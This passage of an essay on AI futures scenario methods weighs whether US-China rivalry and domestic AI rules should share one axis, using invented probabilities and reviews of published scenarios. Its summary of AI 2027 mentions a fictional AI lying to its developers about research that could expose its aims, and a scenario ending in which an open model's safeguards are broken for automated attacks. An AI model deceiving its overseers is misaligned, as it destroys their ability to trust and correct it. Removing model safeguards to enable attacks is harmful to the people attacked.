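| Two independent axes | Rivalry does not change the odds of weak rules | Any link between the two | The link is weak or unknown |
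| Rivalry as a cause | Reducing rivalry would make weak rules less likely | Other causes of weak rules | The user can influence the rivalry |
| Common cause | A third factor drives both | Any direct effect of rivalry on rules | The third factor explains the evidence better |

The best defence of the merged axis is its simplicity. The paper *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method* acknowledges the "highly attractive, apparent simplicity" of the four-corner grid, and a merged axis is simpler still. Readers remember only a few stories, and the number of combinations doubles with each new yes-or-no uncertainty. By merging rivalry and rules, a builder can use the second axis for something else, such as the speed of AI progress, and still write only four stories. The two ends of the merged axis are also the futures that politicians argue about most. A hospital deciding whether to buy AI diagnostic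 tools may need no more detail than that about Washington and Beijing.

A plan that works at both ends of an axis merging rivalry with domestic rules can still fail under other combinations of the two. In a world of fierce rivalry and strict rules, an American AI company would face export bans and compulsory audits at the same time, a combination found at neither end of the axis. Convergence Analysis similarly criticizes studies that test each uncertainty separately, since they miss the effects of combining them.

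Putting rivalry and domestic rules on two independent axes restores the futures that a single axis leaves out. A builder can use this grid without believing that rivalry and rules are unrelated, as long as nobody treats the four corners as equally likely or calculates their probabilities by multiplying the odds on each axis. The grid is a sensible default when experts disagree about the link, but it doesn't help a diplomat judge whether better relations would affect domestic law.

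A builder who thinks rivalry causes weak rules can draw a tree instead. The tree splits first into fierce or mild rivalry, then into weak or strict rules, with the odds of weak rules depending on the level of rivalry. This suits a foreign ministry, which has some influence over how fierce the rivalry is. The builder should have evidence that rules weakened after rivalry intensified, and preferably that someone with power over the rule gave rivalry as the reason, as President Trump did when he refused to sign the testing order in May 2026. A tree that includes no other cause of weak rules makes diplomacy look more powerful than it is.

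In the common-cause structure, a third factor becomes the axis, and both rivalry and rules follow from it in the stories. Industry influence is an obvious candidate. Abiri argues that officials and companies use security rhetoric strategically, to minimize both international and domestic constraints. That explains why people talk about rivalry, but a scenario axis usually measures actual competition between states. Lobbying might also increase that competition, for example by blocking an agreement with Beijing, but a scenario builder would have to argue that it does.

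Faster AI progress may be a better candidate for a common cause of rivalry and weak rules. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) says that safety and governance measures tend to lag behind capability, and that greater capability encourages arms-race dynamics. Faster progress could therefore intensify rivalry and leave rules further behind, even if neither affected the other.

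### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that high rivalry has a probability of 0.7, and that weak rules have a probability of 0.7 if rivalry is high and 0.4 if it is low. High rivalry with weak rules then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and low rivalry with weak rules has a probability of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The other two combinations are calculated the same way. The total probability of weak rules is 0.49 + 0.12 = 0.61.

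| Future | Original numbers | Independent axes with the same totals | Merged axis, rescaled to add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High rivalry, weak rules | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| High rivalry, strict rules | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Low rivalry, weak rules | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Low rivalry, strict rules | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

Merging rivalry and domestic rules into one axis leaves out a third of the probability (0.21 + 0.12 = 0.33), including the second most likely scenario, high rivalry with strict rules, while keeping a less likely one. Anyone who treats the two remaining scenarios as the only possibilities will put the chance of high rivalry with weak rules at 73% instead of 49%.

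Independent axes are more accurate in this example. The probability they give each corner of the grid is off by about 0.06, so roughly 13% of the total probability is in the wrong place, compared with 33% for the merged axis. The merged axis would be more accurate only if the link between rivalry and weak rules were much stronger. With the same overall probabilities of high rivalry and weak rules, the probability of weak rules would have to be above about 0.77 under high rivalry and below about 0.23 under low rivalry, a gap of about 54 percentage points, compared with 30 in the example.

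None of this shows what would happen if the rivalry ended. Ending it would cut the probability of weak rules from 0.61 to 0.40 if rivalry causes the whole difference, but the probability would stay at 0.61 if a common cause does.

A common cause can produce the same four numbers. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, high rivalry and weak rules each have a probability of 0.91. If it is slow, high rivalry has a probability of 0.49 and weak rules 0.31. Once we know the speed of progress, also knowing the level of rivalry doesn't help predict the rules. The probability of high rivalry with weak rules is then half of 0.91 × 0.91 plus half of 0.49 × 0.31, which is 0.49, as before.

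In this version, someone who learns that rivalry is low should still lower the probability of weak rules to 0.40, because low rivalry suggests that AI progress has been slow. However, a diplomat who ended the rivalry without slowing AI progress would not change the rules. A forecaster would make the same predictions with either structure, but the diplomat needs to know which one is right and can't tell from the four probabilities.

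A builder who considers the two explanations equally likely would put the probability of weak rules after the rivalry ends at about 0.5. Reporting 0.40 and 0.61 separately is more useful, because the average doesn't distinguish a policy that might work well or not at all from one that reliably works a little.

### Developer duties and security controls

"Weak rules" in the example means weak duties on developers. A scenario builder who measures the strictness of all AI rules on one axis may conclude that rivalry does not affect them.

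Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probability of tight security controls is 0.8 under high rivalry and 0.4 under low rivalry, while the probability of strict developer duties is 0.3 under high rivalry and 0.6 under low rivalry. The expected number of these two kinds of rule in a country is then 1.1 under high rivalry and 1.0 under low rivalry. The total barely changes, even though rivalry greatly changes the probability of each kind.

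The simplest solution is to keep developer duties as the axis and describe security controls within each story. A builder whose readers care about chip exports or model theft could make the controls a third axis. That produces eight combinations, some of which the builder will probably have to discard.

### Feedback from weak rules to rivalry

Domestic rules can also affect rivalry. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, considers a "Light-Touch" world in which governments regulate AI companies very little. It warns that countries competing for AI investment might keep cutting their rules, and that the technology could upset the balance of power. Its research questions include how China would react and whether it might sabotage American projects. Light rules may also leave a company's model weights poorly protected. A rival can then steal the weights and narrow the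 gap, which may lead the leading country to race harder.

Weak rules could also reduce rivalry. The Government Office for Science notes in its AI scenarios that poor security might lead countries to cooperate, presumably because accidents frighten all of them. A ten-year scenario could include both effects, with a race at first and an agreement after a disaster.

How much feedback matters depends on the strength of both links. In the example, high rivalry adds 30 points to the chance of weak rules. Suppose that weak rules also add 26 points to the chance of high rivalry the following year. If a lobbying campaign permanently raised the chance of weak rules by 10 points, the loop would eventually increase that to 10.8 points. A builder could ignore such a small addition. If each link were worth 70 points, the same campaign would eventually raise the chance of weak rules by almost 20 points.

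Builders who want to include feedback loops can use cross-impact balance analysis, which *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) explains. Experts score how strongly each outcome of one factor promotes or hinders each outcome of another. The builder then adds up the scores for a combination of outcomes, which is consistent if every factor's chosen outcome scores at least as high as its alternatives. According to *Polyscene* (2026), such methods show how trends can reinforce or dampen one another.

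A small invented case has three factors:

- High rivalry gives one point to weak duties, and low rivalry gives one point to strict duties.
- Strong industry influence gives two points to weak duties, and weak influence gives two points to strict duties.
- Weak duties give one point to high rivalry, and strict duties give one point to low rivalry.

Only two of the eight combinations are consistent. One has strong industry influence, weak duties and high rivalry, and the other has the opposite of each. Without the feedback scores, four combinations are consistent, including high rivalry with strict duties and low rivalry with weak duties. One modest judgement about feedback therefore merges rivalry and duties into a single axis again. The method helps expose assumptions like this one, but an inconsistent combination may only be less likely, so builders should hesitate before discarding it.

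### AI 2027 and its sequel

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), is a single detailed forecast with two endings rather than a set of scenarios built on axes. Its stated goal is "predictive accuracy". A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is in "twin arms races" against both China and its American competitors. In the story, in mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, its best models are about six months behind, and its government begins to nationalize AI research.

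The story in AI 2027 splits when OpenBrain's researchers discover that their AI has been lying about research that could expose its true aims. The company must either continue at full speed or go back to a less capable model. According to the summary, the pressures against slowing down are that China is only a few months behind and that the company and Pentagon officials making the decision would lose power.

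This scenario comes closest to treating rivalry as a cause that does not determine the outcome. Its two endings start from roughly the same premises, so the same fierce rivalry can lead to recklessness or caution. Fear of China and the decision-makers' own interests both favour speed, so a reader cannot separate their effects. A company and a few officials make the choice, rather than a legislature, so a reader learns more about voluntary caution under rivalry than about domestic law.

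The same team published a more hopeful scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway improvement in AI, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo wanted companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights". This would place a strong duty of transparency on developers while keeping the weights secret for security.

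Plan A and the race ending resemble the two ends of an axis that merges rivalry with domestic rules. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, caution begins under fierce rivalry. None of the three stories starts from calm relations and weak rules, where diplomacy succeeds but companies still have very few obligations to the public. That future has a probability of 0.12 in the example.

### The British government's scenarios

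*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the Government Office for Science, has six axes, including security and global cooperation. Its glossary repeats the advice that axes should be independent, but an annex describes links between them, suggesting for example that low cooperation may encourage "a disregard for security". Independence is therefore an aim that the six axes do not fully meet.

For its original set of scenarios, the office used five axes with two extremes each, which made 32 combinations. The team tested each outcome against every other and removed the combinations it found implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the final five. This is a practical way to handle linked axes, but if a group decides early that fierce rivalry and strict rules cannot go together, it will remove that combination before anyone can vote for it.

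The updated scenarios score each axis from 1 to 5.

| Scenario | Security | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 4 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 2 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 5 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 1 | 1 |

The two scores tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of about 0.7. Transformation Economy is the exception, with fairly safe AI in a world with very little cooperation. The office thus kept at least one mixed future that would be hidden if the two scores were merged into one axis.

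These scores are only a rough guide to rivalry and domestic rules. The security axis measures whether AI stays under control and how much damage criminals do with it, both of which depend on technology as well as law. None of the axes measures domestic regulation. The office deliberately left out British policy so that officials could test their own proposals against the scenarios. That works for British rules, but those officials don't control American rules, which could have been an axis.

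Take-Off shows why scenario builders need to treat developer duties and security controls separately. In that scenario, an intense arms race between the United States and China pushes safety aside, yet security controls are tight. The American government controls access to the most advanced systems, and major developers stop releasing open models to guard their weights.

### The Centre for Future Generations scenarios

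The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, cut a list of 25 possible factors to nine. It chose factors that were as causally independent as possible and left out those it considered too far "upstream" or "downstream". The final list includes an escalating US-China rivalry and a multilateral safety agreement, but not domestic regulation.

The think tank counted a situation as rivalry only if both governments had launched large projects, such as investments of more than $10 billion, to gain a decisive advantage over the other through AI. This definition stops a scenario builder from mistaking talk of a race for an actual one. But it also excludes much of what people meant by rivalry in 2025 and 2026, when export controls and speeches were more common than crash programmes.

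Nine yes-or-no factors make 512 combinations. The team discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, including any with an arms race but no automated AI research. That is reasonable under the team's strict definition of an arms race, but a looser definition would allow one much earlier.

One of the upstream factors that the causal filter removed from the core list was the 2024 American presidential election. The think tank expected the election to shape both regulation and the likelihood of a strategic race with China, so it may be a common cause of both. Scenario builders who use such a filter should still consider the excluded factors when explaining why two of the remaining ones are correlated.

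The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, each with two endings. It arranges the scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how centralized its development is. One of its takeaways is that market incentives and geopolitical rivalry both encourage superficial safety measures.

An ending called "Decentralised mayhem" combines worsening relations with strict rules, which a single axis merging rivalry and domestic rules could not represent. A research collective breaks the safeguards on a powerful open model, uncensored versions spread online, and hackers use them for a wave of automated attacks. Relations between the major powers worsen, and governments often ignore attacks on their rivals. The United States, the EU and China nevertheless rush through matching laws that ban the open publication of very large models. The ban is partly a security control, but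 it binds the countries' own developers and responds to alarm about actual attacks.

### Steps for a builder

1. Identify who will use the scenarios. Leave anything that person controls out of the axes, and test it as a policy instead.
2. Define rivalry by events that an outsider could check, such as new state projects, export controls or a verified agreement. Heated speeches should not count.
3. Score developer duties and security controls separately.
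4. Write a paragraph about each of the four combinations of rivalry and developer duties before discarding any. If one seems impossible, look for a country or period in which something similar happened.
5. Estimate the chance of weak duties under high rivalry, then under low rivalry. If the two are close, use independent axes. If the mixed futures together have less than about a tenth of the probability, merging costs little, unless one of them would be disastrous for the user.
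6. Imagine that the rivalry ended for a reason unrelated to AI, such as a change of leadership in Beijing, while lobbying and the speed of AI progress stayed the same. If legislators would then pass rules they now reject, draw rivalry as a cause. If they would not, look for a common cause and consider making it the axis.
7. In stories that cover more than a few years, let the rules of one period affect the rivalry of the next, in either direction.
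8. Publish the combinations you left out and your reasons, along with events that would prove the structure wrong. For a merged axis, one such event would be a strict federal AI law passed while Washington was still tightening chip controls.
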